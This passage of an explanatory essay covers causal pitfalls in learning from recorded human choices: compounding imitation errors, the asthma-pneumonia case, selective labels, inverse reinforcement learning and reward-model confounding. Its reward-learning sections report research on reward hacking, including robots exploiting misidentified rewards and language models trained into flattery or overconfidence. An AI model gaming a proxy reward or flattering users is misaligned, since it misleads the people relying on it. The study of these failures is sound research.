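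The researchers also drove a van at low speed towards a pedestrian dummy that someone pulled across the road on a cart. They selected 60 frames by hand from six trials, and each model had to choose between driving on and braking.

| Choices that matched the human driver's | New model | Vista |
|---|---|---|
| Before the dummy began to cross (30 frames) | 90% | 100% |
| While the driver was braking for it (30 frames) | 100% | 30% |

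All three of the new model's errors came from braking slightly too early. But frames from the same trial resemble each other, so 60 frames provide far less evidence than 60 separate tests. The researchers also counted the driver's choice as correct by definition, and since the driver always braked, no recording shows what would have happened without braking. The model never controlled the van, and it needs about 23 seconds to generate one short video, which is far too long for a driving decision.

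The crash rates depend on people's judgments of whether the generated videos showed a collision. The reviewers saw the videos in random order without the models' names, which prevents favouritism, but it can still be hard to tell whether two blurred vehicles touched. A few disputed labels could explain the difference between 2% and 8% false alarms, which is only three clips, but not the difference between 12% and 86%.

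World models for robots also predict success too often. In one *MiraBench* (2026) example, the instruction specified that a robot would fail to lift a milk carton, but the model generated a successful lift. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that existing models often showed a completed task after a failed grasp. Its own model reduced the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. Robot recordings may lack failures because the operators were skilled or because someone discarded the failed attempts, and these results don't show which.

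A model can become more pessimistic without becoming more accurate. In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), the researchers altered recorded actions, replayed them and labelled every altered replay as a failure, including 580 that had succeeded. A model trained on these labels became less optimistic, but it was worse at telling good actions from bad ones than a model trained on the true results. The gap between the values it gave to successful and failing actions was 0.103, compared with 0.282 for the other model. Even the more accurate model's predictions did not reliably improve the robot's choices.

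### Mistakes the expert never had to correct

A driver who never drifts out of the lane never demonstrates how to steer back into it. A model trained to imitate that driver will drift sooner or later, and its training data will contain no example of how to recover.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the total error from such mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a clone has a 0.1% chance of slipping at each step while it is on the expert's course, and gets every step wrong after its first slip. In a task of 100 steps, about 10% of runs include a slip, with half the task left on average, so the clone averages about 5 wrong steps per run. If the task is twice as long, a slip is about twice as likely and leads to twice as many wrong steps, so the average is nearly 20.

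| Steps in the task | Wrong steps per run if the clone never recovers | Wrong steps per run if each slip costs five steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 1 |
| 400 | 70.5 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 5 |

The growth slows in the last row of the middle column because most runs have already gone wrong.

Spencer and colleagues give a worst case of T²ε wrong steps, which is 10 when T = 100 and the error rate ε is 0.1%. This is twice the figure in the table, and the difference depends on when the slips occur. If the clone is perfect at every step except the first, where it slips 10% of the time, its average error rate is still 0.1%, but each slip spoils the whole run. Since a run can't contain more than T wrong steps, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the limit as the smaller of T and T²ε.

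The right-hand column grows only in proportion to the task's length, T, because the clone recovers. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) stated the condition for this in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If one wrong action can add at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards, the extra cost is at most uTε, where ε is the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches. Ordinary demonstrations give the error rate only in the expert's situations, so DAgger asks the expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches.

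More recent theory has narrowed the cases in which a clone's expected shortfall from the expert must grow with the square of the run's length, T. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) held the number of demonstrations fixed instead of the error rate per step. They assumed that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and that the clone's policy can represent the expert and uses the same parameters at every step. They proved that, with the usual logarithmic loss, the chance of the clone departing from the expert anywhere in a run has an upper limit that does not grow with T. A departure spoils at most T steps, so the expected shortfall grows at most in proportion to T. Growth with the square can return if the expert's choices are partly random, or if the policy has separate parameters for each step.

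Robots face a harder version of the problem because their movements vary continuously. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that appear stable. Plain cloning avoids this if the expert's data are spread out enough, so slightly imperfect demonstrations may be better for training than perfect ones.

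The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition in simulated housework, supplied 20,000 demonstrations of 100 tasks. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, report that these contain almost no recoveries from mistakes, and that a single failed grasp ends many of their policy's attempts. When they generated recoveries for the task of turning on a radio, starting from states in which their policy had failed, success rose from about 50% to between 60% and 75%. When they added 70 corrections by a human operator for the task of setting up a coffee station, the average score rose from 0.267 to 0.367, but a difference of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.131).

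Further training on the ordinary demonstrations closed most of the gap without any recovery data, so some of the early failures probably came from too little training. Larchenko and colleagues also turned failures into short recovery exercises for GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that controlled the robot through software tools. The model solved every exercise they tried, but they did not have time to train their policy on its solutions.

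Recoveries take a lot of work to collect from people. *EgoRecovery* (2026) explains that an operator often has to cause a failure on purpose, check that it is useful, correct it by remote control and reset the equipment. Filming people as they recovered from mistakes with their own hands produced ten times as many usable examples per hour, although the robot still needed some recordings of its own to learn the movements.

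People can also blame compounding errors for problems that have other causes. Many robots carry out several planned movements before they look again, and engineers often justify this by saying that fewer decisions mean fewer chances for error. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, tested this explanation on a simulated furniture-assembly task. Training on expert corrections, which should reduce compounding errors, had some effect on the best number of movements to carry out at once, but switching to an expert who acted only on the present situation had a much larger effect. The original expert relied on memory, which a policy that sees only the last two images can't copy.

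### Patients who survived because doctors treated them

In the mid-1990s, researchers tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals would then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One system learned the rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than average, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. Without hospital care, they would have been at much higher risk.

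Suppose a hospital sends all 1,000 of its pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, where 5% of them die. If they had been sent home, 20% would have died. Among the hospital's other pneumonia patients, 10% die. In the records, p(death | asthma) is 5%, half the rate for everyone else. But the decision to send a patient with asthma home should depend on p(death | asthma, do(home care)), which is 20%. A system that sends home the patients with the lowest recorded risk would start with the asthma patients, and 200 of them would die instead of 50.

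Recording who received intensive care would not solve the problem, because doctors sent no asthma patients home to compare them with. If doctors had sent a few home, they would probably have chosen the mildest cases, whose results would also be misleading.

A system trained to copy the doctors would avoid this mistake, because it would send asthma patients to intensive care as the doctors did. The danger comes from training a system on the patients' outcomes and then using it to override the decisions that produced those outcomes.

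The most accurate models were neural networks. On one set of patients, they gave a patient who died a higher risk score than one who survived 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a much simpler method. The project team still judged the networks too risky to use. The asthma rule could be fixed, but nobody could tell what similar rules a network had learned about other patients, such as pregnant women. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the team could see and correct the single number responsible. Testing on held-out patients would not have exposed the fault in either model, because those patients had received the same care as the patients in the training data.

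Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with records of 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died. Their model adds up a separate risk score for nearly every feature, and doctors can inspect each score as a graph. It learned the asthma pattern again, and also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but would need to investigate further. An expert can delete or redraw a suspicious graph, but the redrawn values come from medical knowledge, not from the records. Retraining without the asthma feature might not be enough, because the model could learn the same pattern from wheezing, which the records also list.

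### Outcomes that only one decision reveals

Those records showed every pneumonia patient's outcome, but only under the treatment the doctors chose. Sometimes the expert's decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome at all. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) illustrates it with bail decisions, where a court finds out whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases them.

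Medical tests create the same problem. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024) point out in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* that test results exist only for the patients doctors chose to test, and that untested patients may differ from them in ways nobody recorded.

Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records. A doctor tests the 200 who look most unwell, and 60 of them (30%) have the disease. Another 40 people among the 800 untested patients also have it, but nobody finds out. If x stands for what the records contain, a model trained on the test results learns

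p(disease | x, tested) = 60/200 = 30%.

To decide whom to test in future, the hospital needs the rate it would find if it tested everyone with these records:

p(disease | x, do(test)) = 100/1,000 = 10%.

The model overestimates the risk threefold because the doctor is good at spotting illness. If the doctor had chosen patients at random, about 10% of the tests would have been positive and the model's estimate would have been right. Counting the untested patients as healthy gives 60/1,000, or 6%, which is too low.

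Held-out data won't reveal this error either, because about 30% of the tested patients will have the disease, as the model predicts. According to *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025), the central difficulty in evaluating such systems is that the data come from the same decisions the new system is supposed to improve. If a system recommends a test for one of the 40 patients the doctor missed, the data contain no test result to show that it was right.

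## Goals and preferences inferred from human choices

A system trained to copy a salesperson who gives useless discounts will give them too, because it learns the seller's actions and not the goal behind them. Developers can instead use the same records to infer that goal, then train a system to pursue it. A system trained to make sales could try calls without discounts, detect that sales held up, and stop offering discounts.

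The goal has to be inferred from people's choices, either the actions they took or the output they picked from a pair. If an irrelevant feature correlates with those choices, it can become part of the inferred goal, and a system trained to pursue that goal will produce as much of the feature as it can.

### Turning choices into scores

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives each option a score, r, and the probability that a person picks A over B is

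p(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

Suppose answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1. Then exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(1) is 2.72, so people pick A 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72) of the time, or 73%. A gap of two points gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Training works backward from the choices people made, adjusting the scores until the formula gives those choices a high probability. When the options are two runs by a robot, a run's score is the sum of the scores of its steps.

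The percentage depends only on the gap between the scores. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, so comparing two answers to one question cannot show whether both were good or both were bad. The formula also doesn't capture differences between people. A rate of 73% could mean that everyone slightly prefers A, or that 73 people in 100 always choose A and the other 27 always choose B. In either case, a system trained on these scores would favour A for everybody.

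### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Reinforcement learning usually searches for behaviour that earns a given reward, while inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces the idea to a 2000 paper by Ng and Russell. The method suits tasks such as scrambling an egg, where nobody knows how to write down a reward.

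One common method starts from a list of features, such as journey time, tolls and hills for a driver's choice of route. It gives each feature a weight and calculates which routes a driver with those weights would take. If the real routes have fewer hills than the calculated ones, the method lowers the weight on hills and calculates again, until the totals for each feature match. An early version correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes that Pittsburgh taxi drivers took in data kept back for testing. Google Maps later applied the approach to 110 million trips, and Rawat and Rust report that this improved the quality of its suggested routes by 16% to 24%.

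Economists had been solving nearly the same problem since the 1980s with dynamic discrete choice models, which infer preferences from a series of decisions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who studies doctors' treatment decisions to learn how the doctors weigh risks against benefits. Economists often infer preferences to predict the effects of untried policies. Denmark, for example, has taxed new cars heavily for so long that its records contain little evidence of how people would behave under a lower tax. Researchers therefore estimated Danish car owners' preferences and simulated their choices under other tax rates.

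Both fields arrive at the same formula. The probability of action a in situation s is

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ),

where the sum runs over all the available actions. Q(s, a) is the total value of the action to the person choosing. It equals the immediate reward, r(s, a), plus the value of the situations the person expects to follow, multiplied by a discount factor, β, for future rewards. The number σ sets how random the choices look. With two options, no future and σ = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

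The two fields explain the randomness differently. In the economists' version, people always take the option that is best for them, but partly for reasons the analyst can't see. In the machine-learning version, people get a small bonus for varying what they do. Both versions give the same choice probabilities, so the analyst can't tell from choices alone which explanation is true.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026), economists usually work with records they can't rerun, so identification is their central problem. Reinforcement learning researchers have mostly worked with simulators, where they can repeat any action and are limited mainly by computing power. A researcher who infers goals from recorded human choices faces the same problem as the economists.

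### Several goals behind one choice

Suppose drivers can take a toll road or a free road, and 73% take the toll road. With σ = 1, the toll road must be worth one point more to them than the free road, but we can't infer the reason from their choices.

Drivers may value the toll road one point more than the free road because they enjoy its smoother surface, whatever happens afterwards. Or they may care only about being on time, which is worth two points to them. If the toll road always gets them there on time and the free road does so half the time, the difference is again 0.5 × 2 = 1 point. Or being on time may be worth four points to them, but they wrongly believe that the free road gets them there on time 75% of the time, so the difference is still 0.25 × 4 = 1 point.

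| What drivers want | Share taking the toll road now | After roadworks make it as unreliable as the free road | After a sign shows how often each road is on time | After the toll rises by one point's worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A smooth surface | 73% | 73% | 73% | 50% |
| Punctuality, with correct beliefs | 73% | 50% | 73% | 50% |
| Punctuality, with a mistaken belief | 73% | 50% | 88% | 50% |

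(The sign goes up before the roadworks, and drivers notice when the roadworks begin.)

An analyst who picks the wrong row will fit the present choices perfectly but may mispredict the effect of the roadworks or the sign. Picking the wrong row doesn't affect the prediction in the last column, because a higher toll reduces the immediate value of the toll road by the same amount in every row. Rawat and Rust cite work that shows more generally which predictions remain valid when the goal is uncertain.

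The first two rows are an instance of a general result. Take any reward r and any function h that gives a number to each situation. The new reward

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × (average of h over the next situations) − h(s)

produces exactly the same behaviour as r, as long as the actions keep their usual consequences. In the example, ignore discounting and let h be 2 for being on time, 0 for being late and 1 before the choice. The punctual driver's reward for choosing the toll road then changes from 0 to 0 + 2 − 1 = 1, the reward for choosing the free road becomes 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and the reward for being on time falls from 2 to 0. That is the driver who likes smooth surfaces.

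More data of the same kind won't help, because there are more rewards to find than independent choice probabilities. With 100 situations and three actions in each, there are 300 rewards but only 200 independent probabilities, since the three probabilities in each situation must add up to one. Economists often make up the difference by assuming that they know the reward for one "anchor" action in each situation. In a study of serialised fiction, for example, researchers assumed that a reader who stops reading gets a reward of zero from then on. But the conclusions can depend on the anchor chosen. An analyst who assumes that arriving on time is worth nothing in itself will conclude that drivers like the road surface.

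Economists also commonly assume rational expectations, meaning that people know the true consequences of their actions. This assumption is risky for records of expert behaviour. In the sales example, sellers offered discounts to 80% of large customers, and the discounts had no effect. A method that assumes the sellers knew this must infer that they value giving large customers discounts for its own sake, by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 points. The inferred goal then includes the sellers' mistake about cause and effect, and a system trained on that goal will keep offering discounts.

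If the goal is known, analysts can infer beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players, who presumably want to win the game. Given that assumption, the researchers could use the direction of each serve to estimate the players' beliefs about their chances.

Watching the same people under different conditions also helps. The roadworks would separate drivers who like the surface from drivers who want to be on time. According to one theorem in the survey, two environments are enough to determine the rewards, up to a constant, if the consequences of actions differ enough between them.

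The distinction also matters for robots. Generative adversarial imitation learning trains a policy whose actions are hard to tell from the expert's. It also produces a score for each action, which depends on how the world worked during training. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged ant trained this way failed completely when the researchers disabled two of its legs. An ant trained with a related method, which learns the reward separately from the function h, developed a new way to crawl. The proof that this separation works requires a world without chance and a reward that depends only on the situation, and both conditions are rare in economic data.

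### Accurate reward models that made robots fail

These problems arise even with perfect data about choices. In practice, a reward model also has to infer which features of the situation people were responding to. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of how this inference fails. It used small networks and simulated robots, so its figures are now mainly of historical interest, but it separates the possible causes of failure unusually well.

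The robots had to reach a target, feed a patient with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a patient's arm. The researchers wrote a true reward for each task and trained an expert policy on it. They disturbed the expert's movements by varying amounts to get both good and bad runs. They then used the true reward to decide which run in each pair was better. They trained a reward model on 52,326 such comparisons, then trained a new policy to maximise the model's score.

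| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success of the policy trained on the reward model | Success of a policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The failures came from errors in the reward model, not from poor optimisation. In the feeding task, the new policy, which was trained on the reward model, scored an average of 277 under that model, while the better policy scored 124. Under the true reward, the new policy earned −27 and the better one earned 129.

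In most of the recorded feeding runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. Suppose the spoon's position is 30 cm when it is in front of the face, 0 at the mouth and −20 cm when it is behind the head. The correct rule is to get the position as close to 0 as possible. But the rule "make the number as low as possible" gives the same ranking on every run where the spoon stays in front of the face. The reward model learned something close to this second rule, which ranks −20 as better than 0, so the robot moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it.

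The accuracy test couldn't reveal this, because the test runs came from the same disturbed expert as the training runs and rarely went behind the head either. Training a policy on the reward model means searching for behaviour that scores highly, and that search led directly to the region where the two rules disagree. In the reaching task, the model correctly ranked a run with a folded arm below a run that reached the target, but it gave a very high score to a folded arm that spun fast. The optimisation itself causes the distribution shift here, whereas a clone's shift comes from accumulated mistakes.

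The true reward for the reaching task depended on the distance to the target and the effort used, but the model also received irrelevant inputs, namely joint angles and speeds. Removing these inputs greatly improved the policy but only slightly raised accuracy on held-out comparisons. Elsewhere in the study, models with over 99% accuracy sometimes still produced bad policies.

A reward model can also learn to reward an effect of success instead of success itself. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built a small grid world in which an agent carries a glass of water to a goal square. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. In runs where the agent goes straight to the goal and stops there, calm water strongly indicates success. But the water is calm there because the agent has arrived and stopped,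 so an agent rewarded for calm water can earn that reward by standing still anywhere.

This is reverse causation in the reward. In a version of the task with lava to avoid, the standard method averaged a return of 8.7 over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 12.8. The results varied because some reward models learned the real goal and others learned the false one. A method that chose which runs to compare next averaged 17.7, with a standard deviation of 2.0, though five training runs are only weak evidence of a difference.

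### Good qualities that usually occur together

When features of a language model's answers occur together, both are often desirable, and the reward model has to learn how much each one matters. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, tested this with a public dataset of answers rated from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and, separately, for following instructions. They defined the true reward as one quarter of the truthfulness rating plus three quarters of the instruction-following rating, and used it to pick the better answer in each pair. The reward model was trained on the text and the choices, but not the ratings.

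Suppose answer A gets 5 for truthfulness and 3 for following instructions, while answer B gets 3 and 4. A's true reward is 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 3 = 3.5, and B's is 3.75, so B is better. A model that weighted the two ratings equally would score A at 4 and B at 3.5, wrongly ranking A higher. If one answer were better on both ratings, any positive weights would produce the right ranking, so comparing the two answers would give no information about the weights.

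Only pairs of answers where the two qualities conflict are informative, and these pairs become rarer as the qualities become more correlated. If the differences between answers follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of conflicting pairs is 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π. This share is 50% when ρ is 0, about 30% when ρ is 0.6, and 14% when ρ is 0.9. The correlation in the full collection is 0.63.

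The researchers trained models on sets of 15,000 pairs with different correlations. They tested each model on new pairs of the same kind, then on a set of only conflicting pairs, where the correlation was −0.8.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy with the same correlation | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

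With a training correlation of 0.6, accuracy falls from 67.8% on the ordinary test to 59.7% on conflicting pairs, where the correlation is broken. Part of that fall occurs because conflicting pairs are harder. Even the model trained without any correlation lost 4.8 points on them. Raising the training correlation to 0.6 lowered accuracy on conflicting pairs by another 4.8 points, but on the ordinary test by only 1.5 points.

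This is a partial failure of overlap. Some conflicting pairs remain even at 0.9, so a model could still learn the right weights with unlimited data, but it would need far more comparisons than the size of the dataset suggests.

### Users who judge answers to their own questions

Companies often collect preferences from chatbot users, who type a question, see two answers and pick one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the same person writes the question and judges the answers, so anything about the user that affects both is a confounder. They give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other people and also prefer more technical answers.

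Suppose 500 users ask about specialist topics and 500 ask about everyday ones. Doctors make up 450 of the first group and 50 of the second. Whatever the topic, doctors pick the technical answer over the plain one 90% of the time, and other people pick it 20% of the time.

| | Doctors who pick the technical answer | Others who pick the technical answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist questions | 405 of 450 | 10 of 50 | 415 of 500 (83%) |
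| Everyday questions | 45 of 50 | 90 of 450 | 135 of 500 (27%) |

A reward model given only the questions and answers will learn that specialist questions need technical language, even though the topic doesn't affect anyone's preference. If the company assigned the questions at random, half of each kind would go to doctors, and people would pick the technical answer 55% of the time for both kinds.

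The 83% forecast remains accurate as long as the same people ask the same questions. It is wrong for the 50 people who aren't doctors, such as a patient with a rare diagnosis, because 80% of them want the plain answer. It will be wrong for many more people if large numbers of patients start using the service.

To study this confounding, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a set of comparisons from Anthropic. In one part, people asked for help and chose the more helpful answer. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the more harmless one. People's aim in choosing therefore matched the type of prompt. Other researchers had already added artificial judgements for the missing combinations, such as which answer to a provocative prompt was more helpful, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could vary how often aim and prompt type matched in the training data.

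The study compared three designs, all of which received the user's aim. The base model treats the aim as one more input. The second design summarises the text in a shared network, then scores the summary with one of two separate networks, one for each aim. The third adds an adversary, as in the copycat remedy, to train the shared network to leave the user's aim out of its summary. Because the aim predicts the type of prompt well in the training data, a summary that leaves out the aim should also leave out the prompt type. The loss on people's choices has the opposite effect, since it trains the shared network to keep whatever information the scoring networks need.

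| Training examples in which aim and prompt type match | Base model | Separate scoring networks | With the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The table shows accuracy on mismatched cases only, where guessing would score 50%. When aim and prompt type always matched in training, every model scored below 55% on these cases, although they scored 64% to 68% on matched ones. The adversary gave the worst result of the three in that setting, but it helped when 3,000 of the 30,000 training examples were mismatched. A clever design can make better use of a small share of mismatched examples, but this one did not help when there were none.

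The remedy also requires a label for each user's aim. The researchers had these labels because they built the dataset around two known aims. Ordinary users have many aims and seldom state them, so the aim becomes a hidden confounder, like the brake lights the drone couldn't see. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest that companies ask users to briefly explain their choices, or infer users' aims from earlier conversations. They think the best solution is to randomly assign questions to a representative group of people, though this means paying people to judge answers to questions they didn't ask.

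### Reward models built to ignore length and flattery

Some irrelevant features are so common that developers can name them in advance. People often choose longer answers, and answers that agree with them, so reward models learn to score both highly. Causal reward models are trained to remove these influences. Their scores are meant to stay the same if only an answer's length or its agreement with the person changes.

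Developers rarely have two versions of an answer that differ only in length. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) therefore check a weaker condition. They group answers by the unwanted feature, such as length, and add a penalty to the usual training loss when the distribution of scores differs between groups.

To study flattery, researchers added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. They trained reward models on these pairs, used each reward model to train a language model, and then sampled 50 answers from each language model for every test question.

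| Reward model | Questions for which all 50 answers contained the phrase |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.67% |
| Penalty applied to all answers together | 62.64% |
| Penalty applied separately to preferred and rejected answers | 19.78% |

A calculation shows why the last version works better. In 1,000 pairs, the phrase appears in 800 preferred answers and 200 rejected ones. A perfect reward model that ignores the phrase would give every preferred answer 1 and every rejected answer 0, so answers with the phrase would average 0.8 and answers without it 0.2. If the penalty compares all the answers together, it punishes the model for this difference. If it compares preferred answers only with other preferred answers, both averages are 1 and the penalty is zero.

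The improvement may be much smaller than the table suggests, because a question drops out of the count if even one answer lacks the phrase. If the phrase were equally likely in every answer, the fall from 92.67% to 19.78% of questions would correspond to a fall from about 99.8% to 96.8% of answers. The real rates probably differ between questions, so the true fall could be larger, but the published measure can't show whether it is. The user's suggested answer was also always correct in these prompts, so the phrase was true. The experiment therefore tests whether the method can remove a planted habit, and provides little evidence about whether a model will contradict a user who is wrong.

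The method had mixed effects on accuracy. In a test on restaurant reviews, where mentions of price were misleading, the separate penalty raised accuracy on reviews that mentioned price from 71% to 99%. On film reviews that mentioned music, the separate penalty lowered accuracy from 74% to 56%, while the penalty on all answers together raised it to 88%. A developer wouldn't know beforehand which version to use.

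For length, Wang and colleagues found that a stronger penalty led the reward model to rank shorter answers higher. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) instead splits the model's internal summary of an answer into a part that should affect the score and a part that shouldn't. On mathematical problems, the model's average score for preferred answers hardly changed with their length (the standard deviation across length groups was 0.03). Kobalczyk and van der Schaar list formatting as another feature that reward models can mistake for quality. Wang and colleagues' penalty could treat bullet points in the same way as length, but they did not test it on formatting.

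### Removing one bias and strengthening another

A flat score on recorded answers doesn't guarantee good behaviour after training, for the same reason that passing an accuracy test didn't guarantee it for the feeding robot's reward model. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that when developers remove one irrelevant feature from a reward, training may put more pressure on another.

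Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter language model using a popular reward model, and deducted points for every token (a word or part of a word) in the answer. They ran the training four times at each of three penalty strengths.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
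| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions and the rate at which the model gave in to users who disagreed with it did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy where they had started, so the penalty caused the changes. The researchers argue that cautious phrases take up space, so a model trained to be brief drops them, and the reward model scores the result as confident. This explains the rise in confidence well, but it may not explain the 15-point drop in trivia accuracy, because a model that writes less may also leave out reasoning that would have led it to the right answer. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of dropping cautious phrases from the effect of dropping reasoning.

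The way a correction is measured can also make it look successful. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published method that adjusts reward models' scores for length. Across a set of prompts, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But a system choosing an answer compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four strongest reward models scored longer answers lower after the correction, and in three of them the link with length was stronger than before. On a set of maths problems, all five models tested favoured longer answers after the correction. For one of them, choosing the highest-scoring of several answers then lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.

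They also proved that no test on a fixed set of answers can show whether a correction to a reward model will work. Their proof constructs four cases with the same reward model, correction and test set, so every possible test score is identical, even for a tester who knows the true reward. The cases differ only in the language model that developers train. In the first, the correction works. In the second, it works but strengthens another bias. In the third, that other bias cancels the benefit or does harm, and in the fourth, the correction removes something useful. To tell the cases apart, developers have to train a model on the corrected reward and measure its outputs, including features they weren't trying to change.

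Lamparth and colleagues found no such evidence in any of the 30 published works on reward biases that they surveyed. Twelve reported better results after training but measured too few other features to rule out a substitution. Even a thorough check covers only the features it measures. A penalty on length, for instance, could encourage flattery, although it did not do so in the trivia experiment. Among 14,375 answers by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter.

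### Preferences that the system helped to form

People's preferences may change as they get used to what a system gives them, although the discussion so far has treated those preferences as fixed before the system acts. If so, the preferences that developers record later are partly an effect of the system's earlier outputs, and a reward model trained on them will reward the system for continuing to produce similar outputs.

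Suppose 1,000 people start using an assistant that always writes long answers. At first, half prefer long answers and half prefer short ones. Six months later, 100 of those who preferred short answers have come to prefer long ones, so 60% prefer long answers in a new survey. The survey accurately measures what people want now, but if the company had launched an assistant that wrote short answers, and habits formed just as easily, 40% would now prefer long answers.

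The same survey result could arise without anybody changing their mind. If 167 of the 500 people who preferred short answers stopped using the assistant, 500 of the remaining 833 users, or 60%, would prefer long ones. The company should respond differently to this selection effect, because its record now leaves out the people it has disappointed.

People's choices can also change because their situation has changed. In the study of serialised fiction that Rawat and Rust describe, free access to weaker episodes led some readers to buy more episodes later. In the study's model, readers' tastes stay fixed, but a reader who is further into a story has more reason to pay for the next part. A rise in purchases after free access therefore does not by itself show that readers' tastes have changed.

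To separate these explanations, a company could randomly assign new users to an assistant that gives long answers or one that gives short answers. Months later, it would ask everyone, including those who had left, to judge the same pairs of answers. None of the reward model experiments described above measures this effect. Tien and colleagues and Chen and colleagues simulated the human judge with a fixed formula, and the language model studies did not follow the same people over time.

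## Instrumental variables for learning from demonstrations

A developer with an archive of old recordings can't randomly assign users to different assistants, as a company can with new users. But part of the variation in an archive is sometimes as good as random. Economists have used such variation since the 1920s to measure causal effects when a confounder is hidden. They call a variable that supplies this variation an instrument.

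Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, gives the example of an airline whose ticket prices and sales both surge during the holidays. A system trained on the airline's records may treat higher prices as a cause of higher sales. Fuel costs can correct this mistake because they affect ticket prices but not how many people want to fly. If sales fall when fuel costs push prices up, the higher price is the likely reason. The coin toss that assigns patients in a medical trial plays the same role, as the American Marketing Association's *Unpacking the Instrumental Variables Approach* explains.

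An analyst can use fuel costs as an instrument to learn how prices affect sales. Imitation learning research mostly uses instruments to learn how an expert responds to a situation when a hidden factor has affected both the situation and the recorded action.

### A drone in the wind

Suppose a pilot flies a drone along a straight line in gusty weather. When the drone is s metres to the right of the line, the pilot tilts it s degrees to the left. An automatic stabiliser adds its own tilt against the wind, and the log records only the total tilt. The learner should copy only the pilot's tilt, because the stabiliser will still be working when the learner flies.

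Let h be the drone's distance from the line before the latest gust, and u the distance the gust pushes it. The gust is still blowing when the pilot reacts, so the stabiliser adds u degrees. The position and the recorded tilt are then

s = h + u and a = s + u.

To keep the arithmetic simple, let h and u each be +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally likely. Each then has a variance of 1.

| Earlier position, h | Gust, u | Present position, s | Recorded tilt, a |
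|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −3 |

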